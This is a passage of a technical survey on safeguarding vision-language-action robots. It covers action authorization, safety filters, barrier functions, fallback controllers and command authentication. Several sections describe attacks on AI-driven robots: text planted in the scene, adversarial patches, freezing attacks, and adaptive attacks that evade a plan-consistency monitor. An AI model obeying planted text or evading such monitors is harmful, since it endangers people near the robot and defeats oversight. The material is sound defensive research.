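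### Where the comparison breaks down

A software agent's tool call has a name and parameters, so another program can inspect the call and block it. A VLA outputs only numbers, with no label for the purpose of the movement. At seven values per action and 50 actions per second, it outputs 350 numbers per second. Even if engineers treated the whole VLA as one tool that a planner calls with the text "put the bowl on the stove", a program checking that call could not tell how the arm would move or whether someone was standing next to it.

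There is also much less time to check a robot's actions. A software agent that sends files can usually wait several seconds while another program examines the request. If a robot receives 50 commands per second, a check on each command has to finish within 20 milliseconds, or the command arrives late. Checking actions in chunks allows more time per check, but the scene may change before the robot makes all the movements in the chunk.

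Permissions are harder to define for robots than for software agents because the safety of a robot's action depends on physical conditions that can change quickly. A software agent's permission to send a particular file to a particular client usually stays valid from one minute to the next, but a robot's permission to drive through a corridor at full speed can become dangerous as soon as someone opens a door. Robots also have to estimate their surroundings from sensors that an attacker may be able to deceive, while a software check can often look up what it needs in a database.

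Attacks on robots and tool misuse in software agents can both cause irreversible harm, so irreversibility only weakly distinguishes them. A secret can't be recalled once a stranger has read it, while a robot sent to the wrong room can often drive back. Software engineers can prepare for many mistakes by keeping backups or holding changes for review, but a backup can't undo a broken glass or an injured hand.

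Refusing a command can also be more dangerous for a robot than for a software agent. Blocking a suspicious file transfer usually only causes a delay, so software engineers often deny requests when in doubt. Blocking a robot's movement, like triggering an emergency stop, can put people at risk, for instance while the robot is lowering a heavy box towards someone's arms. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a robot without a fail-safe may continue its last action indefinitely when it loses its wireless link. A robot's safety system therefore needs a safe alternative for every command it rejects, such as slowing down, holding the load or backing away.

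### Software controls that work for robots

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, advise developers to assume that attackers can control an agent's language model and to choose its tools accordingly. For a robot, this means removing functions it doesn't need and giving the model no access to the controls for safety functions. Physical access can also be limited. A hospital robot that delivers medicine could have access to only one floor, and its door pass could expire after each delivery.

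Limiting an agent to a few tools isn't enough to prevent misuse, because a single tool can do a great deal. Spot has only five kinds of action, but it can combine them to pick up one object and leave it almost anywhere within reach.

Parameter limits reduce this problem by restricting the values that a permitted function accepts. The server in Nagaraja and colleagues' analysis sends speeds and destinations to the robot without checking that they are within safe ranges. A simple program could check each speed against a maximum and each destination against a list of approved rooms.

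Such limits can be more useful for robots than for software agents, because they reduce the harm from a wrong action as well as its likelihood. A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 15 kg robot has 67.5 joules at 3 metres per second but less than 2 joules at 0.5 metres per second. No similar limit makes it less harmful for a software agent to send a contract to a stranger. But fixed limits have to allow for the worst case, so they slow the robot down even when nobody is nearby.

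A system can also track where each instruction came from. In the hospital example, a program outside the model could accept destinations only from the nurse's request and treat text from the camera as information about the scene. It would then reject the storage room named on the false sign. The program has to enforce this rule itself because labels in a prompt are not a reliable substitute, as Steinberg and Gal found when they labelled speakers.

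Robots can't ignore all the text around them, however. A delivery robot should react to a "wet floor" sign even though the sign has no authenticated source. A sensible rule might allow such text to slow the robot or change its route, but never to give it a new destination. An attacker could still delay the robot with false signs. Provenance checks would also miss an adversarial patch, because the patch changes the model's actions without containing any instruction.

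Confirmation works best before a movement begins. The hospital robot could display "storage room" and wait for the nurse to approve, since waiting is usually safe while the robot is standing still. The display has to show the destination taken from the function call, because the misled model could still write "ward 3" in its own description. An attacker who can alter status messages could defeat this check too. Staff are also likely to approve requests without reading them if the robot asks at every corner.

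### Rollback and slow human approval

Rollback restores a system to an earlier state after a mistake. A software agent that overwrites a document can often recover the previous version. A robot can reverse some movements, but doing so may not restore its environment. Gong and colleagues use x for the state of the robot and s for the state of its environment. Suppose an arm moves 8 cm to the left and knocks a glass off the counter. Moving the arm 8 cm back to the right restores x, but s still includes a broken glass.

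Some email programs let users undo a send by holding each message for a few seconds before it goes out. A robot can similarly check or simulate a movement before starting it. This prevents only the mistakes that the check can predict, and its predictions become less reliable as people and objects move.

People can't approve individual movements fast enough for most robots. If a person takes five seconds to decide, a controller that needs 50 commands per second misses 250. Approving movements in one-second chunks doesn't help much, because the person would take longer to examine each chunk than the robot takes to execute it. Even rare requests can overwhelm staff when many machines make them at once, as happened with Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power outage.

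People can still approve a task, a destination or an unusually dangerous action in advance. But they can't foresee that someone will later step into the robot's path, so a fast program outside the model has to check the robot's movements as it carries out the task.

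## Checking an action before the robot carries it out

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, writes action authorization, the decision on whether a robot may carry out a proposed action, as a function:

ρ = G(a, s, C, e)

Here a is the action the model proposes, s is the estimated state of the robot and its surroundings, C is the set of constraints in force, and e is the evidence that the estimate is reliable, such as the condition of the sensors. The result ρ is one of five decisions:

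- Authorize: the robot carries out the action as proposed.
- Modify: the robot carries out an altered version.
- Block: the robot does not carry out the action.
- Fall back: a backup controller or a prepared manoeuvre takes over.
- Escalate: a person decides.

The May 2026 review reports no experiments of its own. Barak Or, the founder and chief executive of STATE16, wrote it under the company's name, so his conclusion that robots lack a common authorization layer deserves independent confirmation.

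The function leaves out the model's confidence in its own action. This is sensible because attacks such as FreezeVLA work by making the wrong output highly probable.

Much of the research on defences concerns this stage. Liu and colleagues collected 61 records of defences and found that they concentrate on actions and runtime protection.

### Fixed limits and stopping distance

Each constraint can be written as a function c(a, s) of the action a and the robot's state s, and an action satisfies the constraint when c(a, s) ≤ 0. For a speed limit, c is the requested speed minus the maximum. If the gripper may move at up to 0.25 m/s and the model requests a movement of 1 cm in 20 milliseconds, the requested speed is 0.5 m/s. The check rejects the action because c is 0.25 m/s, which is above zero. A workspace limit uses positions instead. For example, c can be the lowest permitted height minus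 the requested height.

Force is harder to limit because many models output positions rather than forces. If the arm's controller behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a target 3 cm below the countertop makes the gripper press down with 2,000 × 0.03 = 60 newtons. To enforce a 40-newton limit, the check needs the countertop's height and must reject any target more than 2 cm below it.

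The limits on a robot's actions belong outside the model that proposes them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ROSClaw, a system that checks actions against configurable limits before execution. When its developers swapped the underlying model, the rate of proposals outside the limits differed by up to a factor of 4.8.

Other limits have to change with the situation. In Or's example, a warehouse robot drives down an aisle towards a pallet. The clear distance it needs is

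d_stop = v·τ + v²/(2b) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay before braking starts, b the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m. If something blocks the sensors' view and only 0.8 m of clearance is reliable, the check refuses the command.

### The nearest permitted action

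Refusing a command doesn't have to stop the robot. A safety filter replaces the proposed action a with the closest action that satisfies every constraint:

a′ = the action u in A_safe that minimizes ‖u − a‖²

A_safe is the set of permitted actions. In the warehouse, the robot can stop within 0.8 m at speeds up to about 1.04 m/s, so a filter would reduce a 1.2 m/s command to 1.04 m/s. If the model's command would move a kitchen arm 3 cm right and 2 cm down, but a height limit permits only 0.5 cm down, the filter keeps the sideways movement and shortens the downward one to 0.5 cm.

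The numerically closest action that a filter allows may not serve the same purpose as the model's original action. For example, if the filter leaves the gripper 1.5 cm higher than the model intended and the next action opens it, the bowl drops from that extra height. A filter also needs the action in a form it can compare with the limits. According to Or, some models instead output waypoints, code or internal signals, which a program has to translate before a filter can evaluate them.

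### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes a robot slow down as it approaches a limit. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, then require

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where k is a positive number. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink. If h starts at h₀, it stays at or above h₀·e^(−kt), so it never reaches zero. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual way to apply this rule, which is to choose the command closest to the original that satisfies the inequality. The general version allows other increasing functions of h in place of k·h.

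For the warehouse robot, let h be the distance d to the obstacle minus the 0.2 m margin. As the robot drives towards the obstacle, h shrinks at the robot's speed v, so the rule becomes v ≤ k·(d − 0.2). With k = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.6 m/s when it is 0.8 m away and up to 0.3 m/s when it is 0.5 m away.

With k = 2, the rule permits 1.2 m/s at 0.8 m, a speed that the stopping-distance check rejected. To keep following the rule, the robot would have to brake at k·v = 2.4 m/s², but its brakes can reach only 1.6 m/s². The guarantee holds only if the robot can execute the commands that the filter chooses. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filter may have no solution when safety requirements conflict with the limits of the motors or brakes, and derives tests that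 identify such conflicts in advance for systems with linear dynamics.

A filter can also leave the robot stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that adding one can create unwanted resting points, some of them stable. For example, if the target is directly behind a post, the filter removes forward motion and may leave no sideways motion to take the robot around the post. An attacker might be able to freeze a robot this way with an ordinary object.

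Researchers have begun to combine barrier functions with VLAs. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites one filter that prevents collisions and another that enforces semantic rules, and proposes a filter that uses the VLA's own attention. Such a filter may share the model's weaknesses, because adversarial patches such as Yin and Zhang's divert that attention.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

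The Simplex design keeps a backup controller ready in case the main one proposes something dangerous. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which one controls the machine.

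The backup doesn't need to be able to do the same job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses. A kitchen arm's backup might only keep hold of the bowl and lift it away from people. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

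The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. At 1.2 m/s, the warehouse robot needs 0.75 m to stop, before adding any safety margin. If the monitor waits until an obstacle is 0.5 m away, the backup can't prevent a collision.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design keeps control for good, so a single false alarm would end the robot's task. They added a way to return control to the main controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check the backup's commands during operation, so the backup doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. In one of their case studies, this prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes output unsafe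 commands.

An attacker can target the switch itself. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a simulated contest in which AI coding agents wrote attack and defence programs for driving software. In the third round, the defenders added a recovery driver, and the car reached its goal in all five matches. In the fourth round, an attacking program published messages on the channel that the recovery driver monitored. The recovery driver gave up control, and the car crashed.

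### When the measured clearance is false

All of these methods rely on an estimate of the robot's state. Suppose the obstacle in the warehouse is 0.8 m away, but an attacker makes the sensors report 3 m. The check compares 3 m with the required 0.95 m and authorizes 1.2 m/s. At 3 m, the formula would even permit 2.6 m/s. If the readings stay wrong, every later check passes, and the robot hits the obstacle at full speed after two thirds of a second. This is a silent failure in Or's terminology, because the software keeps running normally while it authorizes an action that the true state rules out.

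A latency attack can also make the assumed delay wrong. If it increases the delay from 0.25 to 0.6 seconds, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.72 + 0.45 = 1.17 m to stop, plus the margin. A check that still uses 0.25 seconds would let the robot drive at that speed with only 1 m of clearance. The check should measure the delay instead of treating it as a constant.

A more cautious check authorizes an action only if it satisfies the constraints in every state that the evidence leaves possible:

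max over s in U, and over all constraints, of c(a, s) ≤ 0

When sensor readings conflict, the check accounts for every state the robot could be in. If one distance sensor reports 0.8 m and another 3 m, the check uses 0.8 m. In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) calculated the set of possible states for cases where an attacker has falsified so many sensors that the true state is ambiguous, and built a safety filter that accounts for every state in that set. In tests described in *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a filter kept a drone out of unsafe areas while one of its two sensor units was under attack.

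This protection fails if the attacker controls both sensors and makes them agree. An attacker who controls only one can still stop the robot by reporting an obstacle at 0.3 m, so the caution that prevents collisions also makes the robot easier to freeze.

The set also has to grow as information ages. When an image is 260 milliseconds old, a person walking at 1.6 m/s may be 42 cm closer than the image shows. For this reason, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) separates checks before execution from checks during execution. Its tests of checks during execution include a person entering the workspace and a force exceeding its limit after the earlier check has approved the request.

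### Pre-VLA: scoring action chunks

Engineers can write a formula for stopping distance, but not for whether a grasp is likely to fail. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to judge this from examples. A large model, which they left unchanged during training, converts the instruction, camera image, robot state and a chunk of five proposed actions into numerical features. One small network uses these features to estimate the probability that the chunk is valid, and another scores how much the chunk should help the task.

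The training labels came from a critic, a network that estimates how well a simulated run will go. Sun and colleagues penalized chunks that came shortly before a failure, such as a collision or a dropped object. They collected about 1.28 million chunks, roughly 5% of them invalid. "Valid" therefore means that a chunk is likely to lead to success in simulation, not that it is safe near people.

If the estimated probability is below 0.275, the VLA generates another chunk, up to a total of five. If all five fail, the robot executes the one with the highest score, so Pre-VLA can replace an action but never stops the robot from moving. Pre-VLA skips the check during the first 20 steps of a run.

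On test data, Pre-VLA let through 2.0% of invalid action chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. Sun and colleagues state that 20% of the test chunks were invalid, but their error rates and precision are consistent with about 11%. In the data they collected, 5% of chunks were invalid. At that rate, about half of Pre-VLA's rejections would be mistakes.

The checker raised the average success rate of the model RynnVLA-002 in LIBERO from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several candidates brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the checker and not just from extra attempts. But the model performed very poorly to begin with, with 1.1% success on LIBERO-Object. On six tasks that the model already did well, the checker raised the average from 86.5% to 90.7%.

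Each check took 184 milliseconds on average. With the extra proposals, the computation time per step rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds, which Sun and colleagues consider fast enough for most tasks. At ten actions per second, however, a chunk of five actions lasts only half a second, so a robot that waited for each computation to finish would spend more time standing still than moving.

Sun and colleagues did not test the checker against attacks. It receives the same image and instruction as the VLA, so a patch or misspelling might mislead both. If an attack corrupts all five candidate actions, the robot still executes one of them.

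### PROTEA: judging plans step by step

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind MuTRAP, evaluates a language-model judge of the same name that checks plans written in words.

PROTEA starts with a description of the robot's surroundings and removes from it any objects the plan doesn't involve. The judge then examines one action at a time, together with the earlier actions and the current description. If it finds no harm, another call to a language model updates the description, for example to record that a cup now contains bleach. This helps the judge recognize the danger when a much later step uses the cup to serve coffee.

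To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 household plans from a simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. They compared PROTEA with a judge that reads the whole plan at once. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged.

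| Judge | Precision, whole plan, % | Recall, whole plan, % | Precision, PROTEA, % | Recall, PROTEA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 94.6 |

For these models, judging step by step caused more false alarms without catching more harmful plans. They flagged harmless actions that looked suspicious on their own, such as approaching a trash can. PROTEA was more useful for three other models, which found only 51–79% of harmful plans when they read the whole plan at once and substantially more with PROTEA. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may need the step-by-step method less.

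Precision would be much lower in a home, where almost all plans are harmless. Altaweel and colleagues do not report processing time, but a plan of 20 steps needs up to 40 calls to a language model. At one second per call, the check would take up to 40 seconds, which may be acceptable before the robot starts but not while it is moving.

PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and the description of the surroundings is correct. An attacker who can insert text into that description may be able to influence the judge. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, misleading log entries sway models that judge a robot's progress, but no known study has tested those judges against text placed in the scene. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reduces a related risk by withholding the planner's explanation from the judge, so that a persuasive excuse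 can't get a dangerous plan approved.

An alternative is to check actions against explicit rules. RoboGuard, which Or cites, applies general safety rules to the robot's particular surroundings. In its developers' tests, it reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%.

### A plan-action consistency probe

Some VLAs write a short plan before they output an action, which gives a checker something to read. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested such a check in July 2026 on DeepThinkVLA. Although they call it a plan-action consistency probe, its score measures how well the plan agrees with the user's instruction:

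score = 0.5·object + 0.2·direction + 0.15·gripper + 0.15·form

The first three terms measure whether the object, the direction of movement and the gripper's state match the instruction. The last measures whether the plan is well formed. A low score is suspicious.

The basic attack replaces the object in the plan with another one. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the probe works, also puts the correct object's name back somewhere in the corrupted plan. The strongest version also corrects the direction and form. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random attacked run looks more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means chance level.

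| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| Object replaced in the plan | 0.996 |
| Object replaced, correct name reinserted | 0.493 |
| Same, with direction and form corrected | 0.259 |
| Small computed changes to the camera image | 0.551–0.692 |
| Random noise in the camera image | 0.463–0.625 |

At 0.259, the probe rates attacked plans as more normal than genuine ones. In complete simulated runs, reinserting the name cut the share of attacked runs that the probe flagged from 98.9% to 5.5%, slightly below the 6.3% of normal runs it flagged. The attack remained about as disruptive as before, though it reduced task success by only about eight percentage points.

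Image attacks evade the probe without adaptation because the altered image influences both the plan and the action. Trinh and colleagues therefore added a measure of how unusual each action is. Against a strong image attack, the combined monitor still missed most attacks, flagging 27.7% of attacked runs and 8.5% of normal ones. Checking the text alone barely distinguished the two, flagging 4.2% of attacked runs and 3.7% of normal ones.

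They conclude that no combination of the two measures increased task success under this attack. Their scoring guarantees this result, because it counts a flagged run as a failure even if the robot would have succeeded. The flag rates are better evidence of the monitor's weakness. They ran the experiments only in simulation, and the probe requires a model that writes out its plan.

The detector in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* held up better against adaptive attackers than the probe did, probably because it relies on joint sensors, which an attacker with only a patch doesn't control. The probe compares two texts, and the attacker in the test could rewrite one of them.

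### Attacks that pass the checks

The table shows which attacks from the earlier experiments and examples each of these mechanisms could detect, based on analysis rather than tests.

| Attack | Physical limits and filters | Comparison with the authorized task |
|---|---|---|
| The arm lunges at high speed. | Refuse it | Unnecessary if the limits work |
| The arm places the bowl gently on the wrong plate. | Pass it | Can refuse it if the check knows the right destination |
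| The arm freezes. | Pass it | Can detect it only with a deadline for progress |
| A false reading hides an obstacle. | Pass the collision course | Passes it if the destination is correct |
| An intruder changes the command after the check. | Pass the original command | Passes the original command |

Putting the bowl on the wrong plate breaks no limit on speed, force or workspace. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that plan with language models. A plan can satisfy every safety rule and still violate the mission the operator authorized. The paper adds a second gate that compares the plan with protected details of the mission. In the kitchen example, the destination "stove" could be one of these details.

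A VLA's output doesn't include a destination, so one option is to check again before an action that is hard to reverse. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes safeguards that include reviewing each gripper opening or pouring movement before it happens. At that moment, a camera could show that the bowl is above a plate and not the stove. The review needs a trustworthy copy of the user's command, because a misspelling could mislead the reviewing model too.

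The authorization function also cannot detect freezing on its own. When FreezeVLA makes a model end its output immediately, the function has no action to evaluate. If the model instead outputs displacements of zero, the arm satisfies every limit. Detecting either case requires a separate check on the task's progress. Blocking an action also does not determine which stop category applies.

An approved command can still change on its way to the motors, as it did in the Raven II surgical robot. Running the check on trusted hardware protects the decision, but the drive must also be able to confirm that the command it receives is the approved one.

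## Proving that a command is authentic and unaltered

A motor drive can recognize an approved command only if the message carries proof. The proof must show who issued the command, whether anyone changed it, whether it is fresh, and whether the code that handled it was genuine. Cryptographic data in the message can show the first three, but the fourth requires checks on the computers that send and receive the message.

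If only the authorization check holds the secret key, the drive rejects every command that the check has not approved. An intruder on the model's computer can then propose harmful actions but can't send them directly to the motors. This protection is lost if the model's own program holds the key, because the drive then accepts whatever the model outputs.

### One velocity command

Suppose the authorization check on a warehouse robot approves "drive forward at 0.5 m/s" and sends the command to the wheel controller. The message also contains a counter, 4172, and an expiry time 100 milliseconds after sending. Its last part is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the rest of the message and a secret key that both sides share:

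tag = MAC(key, command, counter, expiry time)

The wheel controller recomputes the tag with its own copy of the key. If someone has changed 0.5 to 1.5, the two tags differ and the controller discards the message. An attacker without the key can only guess, and each guess at an n-bit tag succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ.

A recorded message still has a valid tag, so the controller also remembers the highest counter it has accepted. Once it has accepted 4180, it rejects a replay of 4172. But the counter doesn't detect delays. If an attacker holds back message 4181 and everything after it, 4181 is still the next number when it arrives two seconds late. The controller rejects it because its expiry time has passed.

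| Missing protection | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|
| MAC | Write any speed, with a suitable counter and expiry time |
| Counter | Repeat a genuine command until it expires |
| Expiry time | Hold a command back until someone is standing in front of the robot |
| Genuine code | Make the sending program compute a valid tag for a false command |

A missing counter does little harm here, because repeating "0.5 m/s" for 100 milliseconds barely changes the motion, unlike a repeated displacement.

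Expiry times depend on synchronized clocks. If an attacker sets the controller's clock back by two seconds, the late command is valid again. None of these protections prevents an attacker from dropping messages, so the controller also needs a timeout. At 0.5 m/s, a 200-millisecond timeout limits the robot to 10 cm of travel before it starts to brake.

A MAC proves only that someone with the key issued the command, because the receiver could have computed the same tag. A digital signature identifies the sender more precisely because only one party holds the private key used for signing, and everyone else can verify the signature with a public key. Signatures take more computation than MACs.

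### SROS2

SROS2, the security toolset for ROS 2, gives each protected program or group of programs a certificate, a private key and a signed list of the topics it may publish or read. A program that may publish only camera images, for example, can't publish joint targets. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how two participants first prove their identities to each other and agree on shared secrets, then protect their messages with MACs and encryption.

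These protections are off by default, even if all the necessary files are present. According to the official ROS 2 documentation, a program with faulty security files starts without protection unless the developer selects a stricter setting. This keeps a robot running after a configuration mistake, but its owner may wrongly believe that its messages are protected.

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe four vulnerabilities in SROS2 that let an attacker read or inject messages without permission while security was on. They found the vulnerabilities by building a formal model of SROS2 and using a program to search it for violations of security rules. In July 2022, the ROS 2 developers added the suggested countermeasure, a way to revoke certificates, to the development version.

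Another known flaw arises when a robot uses one certificate authority for both identities and permissions, which the documentation describes as common. A program on such a robot can sign its own permissions, and other programs will accept them. Robots that combine ROS 2 with the older ROS 1 are also vulnerable because ROS 1 lacks these protections, and an attacker can enter through the bridge between the two.

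Authentication also adds delay. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) reported that SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some cases. In a later test with a million messages, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) measured an average delay 1.55 times that of unprotected messages, or 4.19 times with an encrypted tunnel (VPN) added. If an unprotected message takes 0.5 milliseconds, the delays would be about 0.8 and 2.1 milliseconds, which is acceptable for a robot that receives a command every 20 milliseconds.

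Averages can hide the slow messages that cause missed deadlines. According to *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026), tests without realistic network traffic do not reproduce the irregular delays that cryptography causes under load. Encryption also adds a lot of overhead relative to the size of a motion command. *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that each message carries a fixed overhead, which is most noticeable for small messages. Seven joint targets stored as 8-byte numbers take up only 56 bytes. Sending messages in batches spreads the overhead, but a robot can't wait long to fill a batch.

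There is little direct evidence of how many robots run with SROS2 switched on. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues cite a survey of ROS users in which 73% thought they had invested too little in protecting their robots and only 26% said their organization had invested at all. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) classes communication protections as mature enough for field use, but that rating does not measure how many robots use them.

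### Message signing for drones

Many drones exchange commands with their ground stations through the MAVLink protocol. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes an optional 13-byte signature, which is a kind of MAC because both sides use the same key. One byte identifies the link, six hold a timestamp, and six hold the first 48 bits of a hash computed from the key and the message. A random guess at those 48 bits has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of being correct.

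The timestamp serves as both a counter and an expiry time. The drone rejects a message if its timestamp is older than the previous one from the same stream, or more than one minute behind the drone's clock. An attacker who held back an entire stream could therefore deliver its first command 50 seconds late, and the drone would accept it as fresh unless it had already reacted to the loss of contact. Sabouri estimates that even a 50-millisecond delay can make a four-legged robot miss a step on stairs.

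PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, has message signing off by default, so anyone who can reach the MAVLink interface can send any message. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) rates this flaw as critical. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, turning signing on has no effect until the owner also installs a key, which PX4 accepts only over USB.

Two weaknesses remain. When an owner disconnects the battery without shutting the drone down, the drone's stored timestamp typically reverts to the day the owner set the key. If the drone has no other source of time when it restarts, it may accept commands that an attacker has recorded since that day. PX4 also accepts unsigned collision warnings, because some devices that send them can't sign. An attacker might use this to send a false warning, though the drone's response depends on its settings.

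Commands need to be signed even when the radio link is encrypted. In the experiments in *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026), a compromised 5G base station decrypted a command to a drone, changed it and passed it on. The drone executed the altered command, while the connection stayed up and the ground station's session looked normal. A signature computed at the ground station and checked on the drone would expose this change, because the base station doesn't have the signing key.

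### Authenticated messages inside a vehicle

Cars have less room for such data because a message on a classic CAN bus carries at most eight bytes. AUTOSAR, an industry partnership that develops standards for vehicle software, therefore shortens both the MAC and the counter in its specification for Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). One standard profile sends 24 bits of the MAC and the lowest 8 bits of the counter, which leaves four bytes for the command.

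Both control units store the full counter, but each message carries only its last eight bits, so the receiver reconstructs the rest. If the last accepted value was 1000 and the next message contains 5, the receiver infers 1029, the next value above 1000 whose last eight bits equal 5. It then uses the full value to check the MAC.

A 24-bit tag is much easier to guess than MAVLink's. An attacker sending 1,000 random guesses per second would need about 4.7 hours on average, so the receiver should also respond to repeated failures. In the 2015 Jeep experiment, the control units could have rejected the false commands if the steering and brake messages had used SecOC and the compromised chip had not held the keys.

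SecOC depends on keeping these keys secret. In 2024, the security researcher Willem Melching and a colleague extracted them from the power-steering unit of a 2021 Toyota RAV4 Prime. Their work also confirms that some production cars use SecOC, but carmakers seldom publish which messages they protect with it, so it is hard to estimate how widely it is used.

### Secure boot and signed firmware

An intruder who controls the sending program doesn't need to extract its key, because the program will compute valid tags for them. Secure boot makes this harder by checking the software as the computer starts. Unchangeable code in the chip verifies the signature of the first program, which verifies the next, and so on up to the operating system, and startup stops if any signature is wrong.

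A robot can check firmware updates the same way, by verifying the manufacturer's signature. The check fails if the manufacturer's signing key leaks or, as with the Unitree update flaw, if an attacker can obtain the key material. A signature proves only that the manufacturer released the software, so an old version with a known flaw still passes. To block it, the robot must store a minimum version number and refuse anything older.

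Secure boot often leaves a large part of a robot's software unchecked. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) pointed out that secure boot protected systems only up to the operating system, while ROS 2 security relied on the operating system and its libraries being sound. In one scenario in the paper, an altered encryption library copied data from a sensor.

Third-party software makes this gap important. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) examined 4,429 ROS-related container images, which are ready-made software packages, downloaded a total of 74.7 million times. Images from outside the major verified publishers accounted for 10.2% of the downloads. An attacker could distribute altered software the same way, though these images aren't necessarily malicious. A robot's developers can sign these packages and the VLA's parameter file. The signature would expose later changes to the file,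 but not a backdoor planted before they signed it.

### Checking commands in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the ordinary operating system can't read or change. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* (Hasan and Mohan, 2023) presents SCATE, a system that uses one to check motor commands. SCATE runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer whose ARM processor has a protected mode called TrustZone. When a program issues a command, SCATE can switch to this mode and compare the command with rules for the robot's current state. For example, a rover that has drifted to the left of its line may only steer right.

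SCATE runs its authorization check where malware in the operating system can't alter the rules. It does not verify who issued a command, so a false command that satisfies the rules still passes.

The main obstacle is time. Switching into the protected mode took about 66 milliseconds. The rover had to issue four commands every 200 milliseconds, but checking all four took 261 milliseconds. SCATE instead checks a random subset, so the attacker can't know which commands are safe to alter. Designers weight each command by importance, and a program calculates how often to check each combination of commands, assuming the attacker chooses the best response.

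Hasan and Mohan tested SCATE on four machines, with at most half of the commands checked per cycle. They triggered each attack at random moments in 1,000 trials. The last column shows the 99th percentile, the delay that 99% of trials did not exceed, converted to seconds.

| Machine | Cycle, milliseconds | Commands checked | Average delay, cycles | 99th percentile, cycles | 99th percentile, seconds |
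|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 200 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Flight controller | 200 | 2 of 5 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Robot arm | 250 | 2 of 4 | 3 | 12 | 3.0 |
| Syringe pump | 300 | 3 of 7 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 |

All four machines met their deadlines with SCATE but missed them when every command was checked. SCATE used 30–47% less processor time than checking every command, but 1.5 to 3.2 times as much as running without checks.

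The delays matter because any false command that SCATE doesn't check goes straight to the motor. A single false command may be enough to open a gripper over someone's hand, and if SCATE checks two of four commands, chosen with equal probability, that command has a 50% chance of getting through.

Hasan and Mohan argue that inertia gives the system time to respond, since a drone with its propellers off doesn't fall to the ground instantly. This is reasonable for the average delay of two cycles, or 0.4 seconds, in which a drone in free fall drops about 0.8 metres. The argument is weaker for a delay of 1.6 seconds, in which the drone drops 12.6 metres.

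The experiment also assumed a perfect checker and used attacks that the checker could already recognize. A standard random number generator selected the commands, and Hasan and Mohan suggest replacing it with a tamper-proof hardware generator. The selection seems to run in the ordinary operating system, where malware might be able to influence it.

With faster hardware, fewer commands have to go unchecked. On a simulated microcontroller, the switch took 2 milliseconds. A controller that runs 50 cycles per second and needs 10 milliseconds of each cycle for its own work could then make five checks per cycle. Hasan and Mohan also suggest collecting several commands and switching once for all of them. This would suit a VLA's action chunks, although the robot's surroundings might change before it executes the last action.

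### Proving which code ran

Attestation lets one computer prove to another which software it is running. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and protected hardware on the robot returns a signed reply containing that number and a fingerprint of the software. The random number prevents the robot from reusing an old reply. An ordinary fingerprint doesn't show whether an attacker has made genuine software behave wrongly while it was running.

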